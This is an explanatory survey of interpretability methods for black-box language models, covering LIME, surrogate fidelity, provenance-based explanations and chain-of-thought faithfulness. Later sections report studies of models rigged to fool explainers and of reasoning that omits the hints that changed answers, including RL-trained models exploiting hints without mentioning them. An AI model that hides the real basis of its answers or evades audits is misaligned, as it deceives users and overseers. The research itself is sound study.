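Influence functions need the training data and the model's gradients, and companies that sell access to a language model usually share neither. A surrogate model requires only a way to send texts to the original model and read its outputs. How much it explains depends on its fidelity, which is how often or how closely it reproduces the original's outputs. For labels, fidelity can be the share of inputs on which the two models agree. For probabilities, it can be measured by the average squared difference between the two models' outputs, which is small when fidelity is high.

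### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). For a text classifier, it works like this:

1. LIME lists the words of the text and describes every variant of it by a row of ones and zeros, $z'$, where 1 means that a word is present. The classifier may work with embeddings, but the explanation uses only words.
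2. It makes thousands of variants by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the classifier on each variant $z$ and records $f(z)$, the probability of the class that needs explaining.
4. It gives each variant a weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance from the original text $x$. The kernel width $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. It fits a linear model $g(z')$ with at most $K$ words to the recorded probabilities.

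The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the surrogate that minimises the weighted error plus a penalty for complexity:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

For text, the penalty $\Omega(g)$ is zero if the surrogate uses $K$ words or fewer and infinite otherwise. Trying every set of $K$ words would take too long, so LIME picks the words with lasso, a type of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then refits their weights by ordinary least squares. With 5,000 variants, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees.

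Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The classifier was right on 94% of the test posts, but the important words in one LIME explanation included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When the classifier was tested on web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy fell to 57.3%.

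LIME outputs a list of word weights, so it is also a feature importance method and has the same blind spots. But LIME's weights, unlike those of other such methods, belong to a model that one can run. In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy and removed them from the surrogate to predict which of the classifier's predictions would change without them. They then compared the results with what the real classifier did. LIME did better than the three alternatives they tried, for four kinds of classifier and two sets of product reviews.

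Because a surrogate can be run, researchers can also measure its fidelity to the model it imitates. A surrogate can be a linear model, a decision tree or a list of rules, and it can imitate a model on just one input or on all inputs.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the right words by applying it to classifiers that were already readable and used at most ten words per prediction. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words these classifiers used. A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction. Another method, which approximated the classifier on all inputs and then took gradients, missed many of the words. This test was easy for LIME, though, because the classifiers' predictions depended only on which words were present.

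LIME can also give a rough picture of a whole model. A variant, SP-LIME, explains many texts and picks a few for the user to read. It scores the importance of each word $j$ by $\sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$, where $W_{ij}$ is the word's weight in the explanation of text $i$, and repeatedly adds the text whose explanation covers the most important words not yet covered. The explanations are still local and are not guaranteed to hold for other texts.

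### The example of "not bad"

A linear model adds up a fixed contribution from each word, so it can't represent a word that reverses the meaning of another. Suppose a sentiment classifier reads the review "not bad". The table gives its probability of "positive" for all four variants, next to the best linear fit with all variants weighted equally.

| Variant | Classifier | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
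| "not bad" | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The surrogate has an intercept of 0.3 and gives "not" a weight of 0.3 and "bad" a weight of 0. The weight of "not" is the difference between the classifier's average output with the word (0.6) and without it (0.3). For "bad", both averages are 0.45. A reader would wrongly conclude that "not" makes the review positive and that "bad" doesn't matter. Each word alone lowers the probability, "bad" from 0.5 to 0.1 and "not" slightly, and only the two together raise it.

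The problem shows up in the surrogate's fidelity, which is often measured by R-squared. This compares the surrogate's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. The surrogate is off by 0.2 on every variant, so its squared errors add up to 0.16. Always guessing the average of 0.45 gives 0.25. R-squared is therefore $1-0.16/0.25=0.36$, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Gradient times input would also return two scores for "not bad", but it doesn't come with a fidelity measure that readers could use to spot the problem.

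One repair is to add a term for the combination of the two words:

$$g = 0.5-0.1\,\text{not}-0.4\,\text{bad}+0.8\,(\text{not}\times\text{bad})$$

This surrogate reproduces all four outputs, and its last term captures the interaction that the linear fit left out. The match is unsurprising, because the surrogate has four adjustable numbers and only four variants to fit. A text with 15 distinct words has 105 pairs, so a surrogate with a term for each pair would need many more variants and be much harder to read.

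Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have no faithful linear explanation if it is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest estimating how faithful the surrogate is on the variants and showing the user the result. This estimate is the main advantage of using a surrogate, and a list of word weights alone leaves it out.

### What LIME's weights mean on text

For several years, nobody had proved that LIME gives sensible explanations on text, even for simple models. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) derived the values its weights converge to as the number of variants grows. They studied the default software, except for the step that limits the number of words.

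To make each variant, the software randomly chooses how many distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely. It then picks the words and deletes every occurrence of each. A variant's closeness to the original text depends only on how many words are missing, so deleting "not" changes the distance as much as deleting "the".

If the text is long and the kernel so wide that all variants count about equally, the weight of word $j$ is, up to a constant factor,

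$$\beta_j\approx \mathbb E[f\mid w_j\text{ present}]-\frac1d\sum_{k\neq j}\mathbb E[f\mid w_k\text{ present}]$$

where $d$ is the number of distinct words and $\mathbb E$ is an average over variants. A word gets a high weight if the model's output is higher when that word survives the deletions than when other words do.

The results for simple models are reassuring. If a model outputs 1 when one particular word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and all others 0. For a linear model, each word's weight is roughly 1.36 times its true contribution. Mardaoui and Garreau also analysed a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gives these three words high weights, with "food" the highest, and leaves the rest near zero. Mardaoui and Garreau also proved that the explanation of a sum of two models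 is the sum of their explanations, which helps with models such as random forests that average many trees.

Their formulas also show that LIME can give the same weights to models that behave differently. One model might output 1 only if two particular words are both present, while another adds 0.5 for each of those words. In a long text with a wide kernel, LIME gives each word a weight of about 0.5 for both models, although one word alone has no effect on the first model and half the full effect on the second. Fidelity distinguishes the two models, because a linear surrogate can fit only the second perfectly.

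The kernel width is harder to justify, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one example, LIME gave the word "came" a negative weight at a width of 0.1 and a positive weight at widths above 0.2. The default width is 0.25.

The guarantee that the weights settle down requires a number of variants that grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with $e^{10/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the width. At the default width, the second factor alone is about $10^{69}$. This is a worst-case bound, and in the paper's experiments the default 5,000 variants gave weights close to those the theory predicts for reviews with around 30 distinct words. For much longer texts, users have to check stability themselves.

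### Surrogates for generated text

LIME fits its surrogate to a single number, such as the probability of "positive". A translation has many words, and each may depend on different parts of the input. *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2017) therefore fits a separate surrogate for every output token.

They made the variants with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a vector and writes a sentence back from it. Small random changes to the vector give sentences with similar meanings. The original model then processes each variant $\tilde x$, producing an output $\tilde y$. For each token $y_j$ of the original output, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether the token still appears:

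$$P(y_j\in\tilde y\mid\tilde x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\theta_j\cdot\phi(\tilde x))}$$

The vector $\phi(\tilde x)$ records which original input tokens remain in the variant, and each entry of $\theta_j$ measures how strongly one input token favours the output token. Across all output tokens, these entries form a graph linking every input token to every output token, which is too dense to read for most sentences. The last step divides the graph into groups so that the links between groups are as weak as possible, while allowing for the uncertainty in each link. Each group then pairs part of the output with the part of the input that explains it.

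Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested their method by treating a pronunciation dictionary as the black box. The dictionary turns "boolean" into the sounds B, UW0, L, IY1, AH0 and N, so a good explanation should connect the double "o" with UW0. The variants were real words that differed from the original by at most two letters. On 100 entries that the researchers had aligned by hand, the method's error rate was about ten points higher than that of a specialised alignment program trained on the whole dictionary. That is a good result for a method that uses only close variants of each word. They also report that their explanations of a translation system resembled its attention scores, which is weaker evidence, given the dispute over attention.

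When a chatbot's prompt changes, hardly any token of a long reply reappears in the same role. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, instead reduces the reply to one number. The method alters the prompt, measures how far the distribution of outputs moves, and fits a weighted linear model to those distances. The model's coefficients indicate which words of the prompt change the reply most, but not which part of the reply they change. ContextCite, which traces answers to their sources, fits a similar linear model to the presence or absence of source sentences.

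### Learning a surrogate once for many prompts

LIME needs a new set of queries for every explanation. A prompt with 15 sentences has 32,768 possible combinations of sentences, so even a version of LIME that deletes whole sentences and stops at 1,000 queries takes a lot of computation. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, do most of the computation in advance. They collect about 20,000 responses from the language model and train a surrogate that takes a prompt and a response and returns an energy, a number that should be low if the two belong together.

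A second network, the interpreter, learns to select the prompt sentences responsible for a chosen sentence of the response, $y_T$. In training, it looks for a mask $m$ over the prompt that minimises

$$E(\tilde x,y_T)-E(x-\tilde x,y_T)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

where $\tilde x$ is the selected part of the prompt and $x-\tilde x$ is the rest. The selected sentences should fit the response well and the rest should fit it badly, and the last term keeps the selection short. After training, the interpreter needs no more queries to the language model, so the total number of queries is lower than LIME's after 20 prompts.

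A surrogate can learn the target model's style without learning what its responses depend on. This happened when the surrogate was trained only to tell the target model's responses from those of people and other models. Rezaee and colleagues gave this version 500 response sentences, each with the prompt sentence it followed from and a decoy on the same topic. It picked the right prompt sentence 57% of the time, barely better than chance. When the training also included mismatched pieces of prompts and responses, its accuracy rose to 95%.

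To test the interpreter, Rezaee and colleagues had language models write biographies from lists of facts. They then ran each model twice more, once with only the selected facts and once with only the others. A separate model judged how far each new text entailed the original target sentence. The table gives the score for the selected facts minus the score for the others, so higher is better.

| Explanation of the target sentence | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Gemma 2 (9B) |
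|---|---|---|
| Energy surrogate | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Sentence-level LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |

LIME scored higher than the energy surrogate for both Llama and Gemma. The surrogate scored higher than Llama's explanation of itself but not Gemma's, although Rezaee and colleagues say it exceeds self-explanations in general. The gap between methods was much wider when they compared the texts by sentence similarity. For Llama, LIME scored 0.301 and the surrogate 0.023. Matching words between the facts and the target sentence scored 0.240. This measure favours methods that pick up shared wording, but the surrogate's main advantage is still that it takes less compute per explanation.

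### Can an equation replace a classifier?

A global surrogate has to imitate a model on all inputs, and an equation is one of the most compact forms it can take. In *From Embeddings to Equations*, Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025) used genetic programming to search for such equations. The search starts from random formulas, keeps those that perform best, and recombines and changes them over many rounds. It penalises long formulas to keep the result readable.

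The text equations took as input the 768 numbers that ModernBERT, a language model for classification, computes for a text. ModernBERT itself stayed unchanged. On SST-2, a dataset of short film reviews, the equations reached an F1 of about 0.95. Sorting newsgroup posts into 20 topics was the hardest of the five tasks.

The resulting equation can be hard to interpret. Suppose it classifies a review as positive when $1.2\,e_{17}-e_{9}e_{204}$ is above zero. This is short and exact, and one can calculate how the answer changes with each variable. But $e_{17}$ is one coordinate of an embedding, and nobody knows what it stands for. ModernBERT still turns the words into numbers, so the equation replaces only the last and simplest part of the classifier.

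The F1 scores of Khorshidi and colleagues also measure how well their equations predict the correct labels, which they were trained on, rather than fidelity to another model. A surrogate in the strict sense is trained on another model's outputs and should reproduce its mistakes. If the original model classifies "not bad" as negative, a faithful surrogate does too, and an equation that classified it correctly would be a worse explanation of that model.

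### Ungrammatical variants

LIME may run the model on texts that no person would write. Deleting two words from "The movie was bad" can leave "movie bad", and a classifier trained on ordinary sentences may respond oddly to such fragments. The surrogate then learns from those responses. The problem is worst for grammar classifiers, because almost every deletion makes the sentence ungrammatical.

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) chooses which words to keep and has a large language model replace the others, instead of leaving gaps, so that the sentence stays fluent. The replacements should preserve the classifier's label in half of the 20 variants and change it in the other half. The kept words must stay unchanged so that the surrogate can separate their effects. LLiMe, an earlier method, lets a language model paraphrase the whole text, which can change the grammar, tone and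 vocabulary at once.

The researchers tested the methods on BERT classifiers, using 150 texts in which people had marked the words that mattered. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one. Random scores would give 0.5.

| Method | Sentiment | Toxicity | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
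| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three tasks, ahead of integrated gradients, which needs access to the model's internals. Mihaila and colleagues call this higher fidelity, but agreement with human markings measures how plausible an explanation seems to people, not how accurately it describes the model. If a classifier relied on punctuation, a faithful explanation of it should score low.

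There are also reasons to doubt that the gain comes from explaining the classifier more accurately. LIME-LLM prefers to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and it tells the language model which label to aim for. The language model's own associations with positive or toxic text can therefore enter the explanation. LIME's score of 0.255 on grammar means that it consistently ranked the marked words below the others, whereas broken text should make its scores noisier and push them towards 0.5. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745 on grammar and 0.664 on toxicity, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the comparison treated the signs of LIME's weights.

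Deleting "terrible" tests what the classifier does without the word, while a fluent variant that replaces it with "great" tests what the classifier does with the opposite. Fluent variants suit someone who cares about how the classifier treats realistic texts, but they require one call to a large language model for each explanation.

### Unstable weights

LIME generates random variants of a text, so running it twice on the same text can give two different explanations. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured this on census records, using a random forest that predicted from age, occupation and four other features. The experiment kept LIME's fitting procedure but drew the 1,500 samples from similar real records. Drawing a second set of samples in the same way changed the most important feature in 8% of 250 explanations. Shuffling the features independently, which breaks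 the links between them, changed it in 16% to 20%.

The surrogates' fidelity hardly changed, with an average squared error between 0.0064 and 0.0066 on unseen real records. Two surrogates can therefore imitate a model equally well and still give different features the most weight. This happens easily when features are correlated, because a linear model can divide the weight between them in several ways. Age, for example, tends to go with differences in job and family circumstances. High fidelity is necessary for trusting a surrogate's weights, but it doesn't show which set of weights is correct.

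Several methods try to make LIME more stable. DLIME replaces random sampling with fixed clusters of data, S-LIME uses statistical tests, BayLIME uses a Bayesian surrogate, and GLIME changes how the variants are sampled. Drawing more variants also reduces random variation, as the theory for text predicts. None of these approaches determines which kernel width to use, and a stable explanation can still be wrong.

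The method in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) changes both the samples and the type of surrogate. It draws samples directly from a small region around the input and fits a model made of straight pieces that can bend at chosen points. On five datasets of numerical features, its error was about 65% lower than LIME's. An earlier method that changed only the sampling and kept a linear surrogate had already reduced the error by 47%, so much of LIME's error on such data seems to come from samples that are too far from the input. Shrestha and colleagues note that LIME's default kernel for numerical data is too wide to be truly local.

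The bends wouldn't help with text, because a word is either present or absent and a straight line can fit any two points. A linear surrogate misses the combined effect of the words in "not bad", so a better surrogate for text needs terms for combinations of words.

### Where fidelity is measured

The R-squared of 0.36 for "not bad" came from weighting all four variants equally. If the empty text instead gets a weight of zero, because it is too far from the original, the linear surrogate can match the classifier exactly on the other three variants, with an intercept of −0.3 and coefficients of 0.7 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad". R-squared rises from 0.36 to 1, though the classifier hasn't changed. LIME's default weights come close to this, giving an empty text a weight of about 0.0003.

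The new weights are correct for deleting a single word from the review. Deleting "not" lowers the probability by 0.7, and deleting "bad" lowers it by 0.4. But for the empty text, the surrogate predicts a probability of −0.3, while the classifier gives 0.5. A reader who assumed the weights described the two words in general would conclude that "bad" is a positive word. Fidelity is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which inputs it covers.

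A surrogate can also have high fidelity on average but low fidelity around the input in question. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and picked 50 places where its prediction was close to 50%. Around each place, Burger fitted a simple surrogate to 3,000 random points. The surrogates' average squared error was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the centre. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so they had little effect on the average. At the centre, the surrogate's probability was off by about 0.19, enough to turn a 50% prediction into 69%.

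Burger also measured how much better the surrogate $g$ was than a reference guess $r$:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{average of }(g-f)^2}{\text{average of }(r-f)^2}$$

This is R-squared if the reference is the average output on the same inputs. With a constant guess as the reference, skill was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.26 near the centre. Burger recommends measuring fidelity on inputs the surrogate has not seen, both close to the input and farther away, and reporting separately whether the variants are realistic and whether the weights are stable. These experiments used synthetic and tabular data, so the size of the effect on text is unknown. But the same arithmetic applies to words, and a long text has far more variants with many words deleted than with few.

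### Models built to fool the explainer

A company could also design a model to look harmless under LIME. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) did this for both LIME and SHAP, another method that scores features by altering inputs. Their classifiers made biased decisions on real data but harmless ones on the artificial inputs that the explainers create. The surrogate imitates the harmless decisions, so its top features don't reveal the bias.

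The attack depends on telling artificial inputs from real ones, so using realistic variants should make it harder. Comparing the surrogate with the model on real inputs may also reveal the attack, because the two should disagree there. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against this attack. An auditor who can send only inputs the company chooses cannot use any of these options.

### Why not use the simple model in the first place?

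In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that where decisions seriously affect people, as in medicine or criminal justice, developers should build models that people can understand directly rather than try to repair such methods. She also argues that explaining black boxes helps to keep bad practices going.

A surrogate with 90% fidelity, meaning that it agrees with the model on 90% of inputs, misdescribes the model's answers on the other 10%, which may include the case of the person affected by the decision. If it agreed on every input, it could replace the model. Ribeiro and colleagues concede part of this objection when they write that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model.

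Rudin also proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats this rule and predicts that it would nearly always exclude black boxes. Such a proof is nearly impossible, so the rule mainly puts the burden on whoever wants to use the black box.

The objection is strongest for global surrogates, which are meant to stand in for the whole model. A LIME surrogate is valid only near one input and couldn't replace the classifier, so its simplicity doesn't show that a simple classifier would have been enough. The objection is also strongest where the inputs already have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. In text, a readable model that only counts words can't represent who encouraged whom. The equations built on ModernBERT classify film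 reviews well, but a reader can't interpret their variables.

For text, the choice is often between a surrogate and no explanation of this kind, and how much a surrogate's errors matter depends on its use. The newsgroup classifier's reliance on headers was a real fault, and accuracy on other web pages confirmed it. A surrogate that wrongly suggests a fault does little harm, because someone can edit the text and test the model itself. A wrong explanation can do more harm when it tells a person why a model rejected their application, since they usually can't run that test.

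## When do the steps behind an answer explain it?

Systems that reach their answers through readable steps can show those steps as the explanation, so they don't need a surrogate model. Danilevsky and colleagues count this as provenance even if the explanation shows only some of the steps.

Database researchers had already worked out what such a record can contain. In *Why and Where*, Buneman and Tan use "provenance" both for where a piece of data came from and for the process that brought it into a database. In *Provenance in Databases*, Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009) give the example of a travel website with one table of agencies and another of tours. A query returns the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours. One result is BayTours, which has boat tours to Santa Cruz and Monterey.

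- **Where-provenance** identifies the cell from which the query copied a value. The phone number came from the BayTours row in the table of agencies.
- **Why-provenance** lists the sets of rows that are enough to produce the result. The agency's row and the Santa Cruz tour are enough, and so are the agency's row and the Monterey tour.
- **How-provenance** records how the query combined the rows. If $a$ is the agency's row and $s$ and $m$ are the two tours, it is $a\cdot s+a\cdot m$, where multiplication joins rows and addition separates alternatives.

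Two queries that always return the same results can still have different provenance. For example, both tables contain the name "BayTours", so its where-provenance depends on which table the query takes it from. Provenance therefore describes one particular computation, as a faithful explanation of a model must.

### Turning a question into a query

Abujabal, Saha Roy and colleagues (2017), in *QUINT*, applied this idea to question answering. Their system answers questions from Freebase, a large database of facts about people, places and organisations. For "Where was Martin Luther raised?" it works like this:

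1. QUINT analyses the grammar and finds that "was raised" is the verb and "Martin Luther" its subject.
2. It looks for a stored template with the same grammatical structure. The template marks which words name a relation and which name a person or thing, and it comes with an outline query that has gaps for both.
3. It fills the gaps by linking "Martin Luther" to the theologian and "was raised" to the relation "place of birth".
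4. Other interpretations may also fit, so a ranking model puts the possible queries in order.
5. QUINT runs the top query and returns Eisleben, a town in Germany.

A short explanation of how QUINT interpreted the name and the verb is enough for the user to see that it looked up where Luther was born, which may not be where he grew up. Asking "Where did Martin Luther live?" gives Saxony-Anhalt instead. A user who meant the American activist can see that QUINT matched the name to the wrong person, and adding "King" to the question changes the answer to Atlanta.

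QUINT gives experts a longer explanation that shows the grammatical analysis, the template, the query and some of the training questions behind the template, such as "Where was Obama educated?" To learn from that question, QUINT started from a known answer, Columbia University, and found the smallest part of the database that connects it to Obama. It then matched this part to the grammar of the question and removed the names to make a template.

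Neither explanation covers how QUINT ranks queries. When asked for the former currency of Germany, QUINT answers "Euro" because the template has no place for "former". A query with the right relation is among the top five, so a user who looks through them can find the Deutsche Mark. But a ranking model made up of dozens of decision trees put the wrong query first, and QUINT doesn't explain that model.

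### From a word problem to a program

In *MathQA*, Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) built a similar system for mathematical word problems. A neural network translates the problem into a program, and ordinary software runs the program. In one of their examples, a rectangular field has an area of 10 square feet, and the task is to find how many feet of fencing it takes to cover three sides, leaving a 20-foot side open.

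| Operation | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| divide(10, 20) | The area divided by the length gives the width | 0.5 |
| multiply(#0, 2) | The fence covers two sides of this width | 1 |
| add(20, #1) | It also covers the side opposite the open one | 21 |

The symbols #0 and #1 stand for the results of the first and second operations. The system produces the operations and the results, but the reader has to work out the middle column. This is easy here but can be harder, as in a problem that asks how long a 110-metre train travelling at 72 km/h takes to cross a 132-metre bridge. The program adds the lengths, converts the speed to metres per second and divides, which gives about 12.1 seconds. It then rounds down to 12, although the problem doesn't mention rounding.

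*Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (Ling, Yogatama and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier system that also writes the text between the calculations. In one training problem, the task is to find the probability that two cards drawn from a pack of 52 are both kings. The solution starts with the set of all possible pairs, of which there are 1,326. Six of these are pairs of kings, so the probability is 6/1,326, or 1/221. The network learns to write one program that produces this whole solution. Most of the program's instructions output a single word, while others turn "52" into a number, calculate the number of pairs and insert the result into the text.

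Danilevsky and colleagues use these two systems to show that explanations differ in coverage, or how much of the process from input to output they include. MathQA's operations don't show how the system got them from the words, while the other system's text describes some of the thinking behind the operations. Example-driven explanations may cover little or none of the process. More coverage is usually better, but Danilevsky and colleagues note that the operations alone may be enough for a technical user.

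However, an explanation that covers more of the process may not be faithful about the part it adds. Ling and colleagues call their explanations more faithful than post hoc ones because the system writes the solution before it picks an answer. This is a good argument for the calculations, since the software runs them. But the words around them are ordinary network output, and nothing checks that they describe why the network chose an operation. The last instruction must output a letter from A to E. The system can do this by looking up a calculated number among the answer options, but it doesn't have to, so even the final answer may not depend on the calculation.

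MathQA also leaves out a step that affects the answer. For each problem, its network generates 100 candidate programs. The system runs them and chooses one partly by how close its result is to an answer option. The displayed program did produce the displayed number, but the system may have chosen it because that number happened to be near an option.

Neither system was very accurate. On the problems Ling and colleagues collected, their system chose the right option 36.4% of the time and MathQA's did so 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Most of the problems Ling's system solved needed only one or two operations, such as "120 / 10 = 12 cakes".

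### Proofs

When an answer isn't a number, the steps behind it can take the form of a proof. An entailment tree combines known facts into conclusions until it reaches the answer. For example, "The spoon is made of steel" and "Steel is a metal" entail "The spoon is made of metal". Adding "Metals conduct heat" gives "The spoon conducts heat". Each step is a small natural language inference (NLI) problem, so a reader can check the steps one at a time. Lyu and colleagues list such graphs as one form of explanation.

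A valid proof can still be an unfaithful explanation. Suppose a model answers that the spoon conducts heat, and it gives this answer only because "spoon" and "heat" often occur together in its training data. Another program then builds a proof tree for the answer. Every step in the tree may be correct, so the tree is a good reason to believe the answer, but it doesn't describe how the model reached it. The same tree would be a faithful explanation if the system could only answer by building it.

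A derivation is therefore faithful when the system computes its answer by carrying out the steps it shows. QUINT meets this condition from the query onwards, and MathQA from the program onwards. In both cases, a trained model picks the derivation, but neither system shows how. Danilevsky and colleagues ask whether a system that shows its program but not how it arrived at the program is explainable in general, or only for some users. It is explainable enough for users who want to check the calculation, but not for those who want to know why the system misread the question.

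### Written reasoning is not executed

Most current language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm might calculate that the third side is 13 cm, then add the three sides to get 30 cm. These steps resemble a MathQA program, but no software runs them. The network produces each token from all the text so far, including the question, so it can ignore a step it has written or use information that no step mentions.

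*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model may write that a triangle's third side is 16 cm, then use 13 in the final sum without correcting itself. Following the written steps would give 33, but the model answers 30, so part of the calculation must have happened outside the text.

Researchers can sometimes see that hidden part. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that part of the network had learned to add "something near 36" to "something near 60", while other parts did more exact arithmetic. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the digits and carried the one. It wrote this explanation after the answer, so the example is weak evidence about reasoning that a model writes before answering.

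Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is faithful only if the conclusion depends on its steps and the text includes every factor that was critical to the answer. It doesn't have to describe every internal calculation. They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and found that the main claims of 21.7% depended on treating the text as an account of the model's reasoning. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

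### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought leaves out something critical by adding a cue to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. The models then often picked that position for new questions. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the order of the options.

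In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, adding six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters a model uses for each token explained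 little of the difference.

A second method first searched the reasoning for telltale words and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The two methods disagreed most about hints that appeal to an expert or to the model's own past answer. The table omits the sixth hint, which reordered the options without adding text.

| Hint in the prompt | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
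|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The word search counts any mention of the professor as an acknowledgement, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model can mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds, so the results depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The wording of the hints probably matters too. In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice the earlier figure, and Young suggests that one reason is that the hints in this study were more explicit.

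The test may also count some switches that the hint didn't cause. Any change to a prompt can change the answer, and with only three other options, some switches will be to the hinted one by chance. Reasoning that omits the hint would then be accurate. This matters most for weak hints, such as the reminder of an earlier answer, which had only 650 influential cases. Barez and colleagues cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider even a smaller amount dangerous.

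A user who reads only the final answer usually won't learn that a hint influenced it. In a rougher comparison that only searched for words, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned an influential hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a simpler explanation is that final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning.

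Training can also create the problem. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. The model increasingly followed the hints even when they were wrong, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, so it did not encourage the model to mention the hints. Young cites a similar result from Chen and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

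Planted hints are artificial, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in responses to ordinary prompts and then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30. Gemma wrote no separate reasoning in this test, but the researchers also tested reasoning models and found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible reasoning, including cases where the reasoning was unfaithful. These examples show that the problem also occurs without planted hints, but they do not measure how often.

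### When the task needs the steps

A chain of thought that omits a hint may still contain steps that the answer depends on. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on questions that the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had answered correctly in at least three steps. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the model's answer depends on the written steps, the error should change it.

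| Test set | Accuracy without changes | Error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

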